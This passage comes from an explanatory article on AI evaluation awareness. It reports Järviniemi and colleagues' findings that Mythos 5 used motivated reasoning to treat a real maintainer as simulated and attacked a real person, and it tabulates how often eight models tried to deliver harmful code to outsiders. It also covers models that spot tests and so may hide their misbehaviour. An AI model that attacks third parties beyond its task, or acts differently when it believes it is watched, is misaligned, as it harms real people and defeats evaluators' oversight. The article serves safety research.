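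Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file didn't show whether the maintainer was an AI. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Anthropic had reported a similar bias in September, after other incidents in which Claude models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet.

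An obvious weakness of the replay is that its maintainer really was simulated, so a model that saw through the edited summary would have been right to think that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replay for this reason. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, which said when asked that a real person would be harmed and had already attacked a real person outside the simulation.

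The incident is only weak evidence against a fully specified world, which would have contained no real maintainer to attack. It is much more worrying for AIs that work in the real world after training in simulated ones. An AI that has learned that nothing in a simulation matters needs to be very good at telling when it is in one, and current models appear not to be, judging by OpenAI's figures. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's tasks are tests, and that it suspects a test in 70 per cent of them and in 10 per cent of real tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, it will suspect a test in 70 tests and 990 real tasks, so about 93 per cent of its suspicions will be wrong.

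### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

To see how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge gave the model a permitted target and a chance to attack someone else. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main explanation in their reasoning when they did not.

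| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
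| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked, which could partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.5.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would act as people intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at spotting the test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's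 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model can also notice that its surroundings are simulated without guessing that people are testing its alignment. This may make it behave worse, since it may think that nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still attempted delivery in about a third. Its score might therefore overstate how badly it would behave in reality, while the newer Claude models' scores might understate how badly they would. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems right, since in one incident a model said that a real person was not real.

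UK AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by developing software that simulates ordinary use of a coding assistant inside an AI company. If OpenAI is right about successive generations of models, such a test will need constant improvement. Models can recognise even OpenAI's simulations based on real conversations when a simulated tool returns something inconsistent.

OpenAI also observes how its models behave in training and in real use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for failures. Observing real use resembles the solution Ofria eventually chose, which was to measure the organisms where they lived instead of in a separate test. He could wait until an organism copied itself too fast before deleting it, because it could do no harm outside his experiment. Armstrong's warning against releasing an AI because it behaved well in a virtual world concerns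 AIs for which waiting would be too dangerous.
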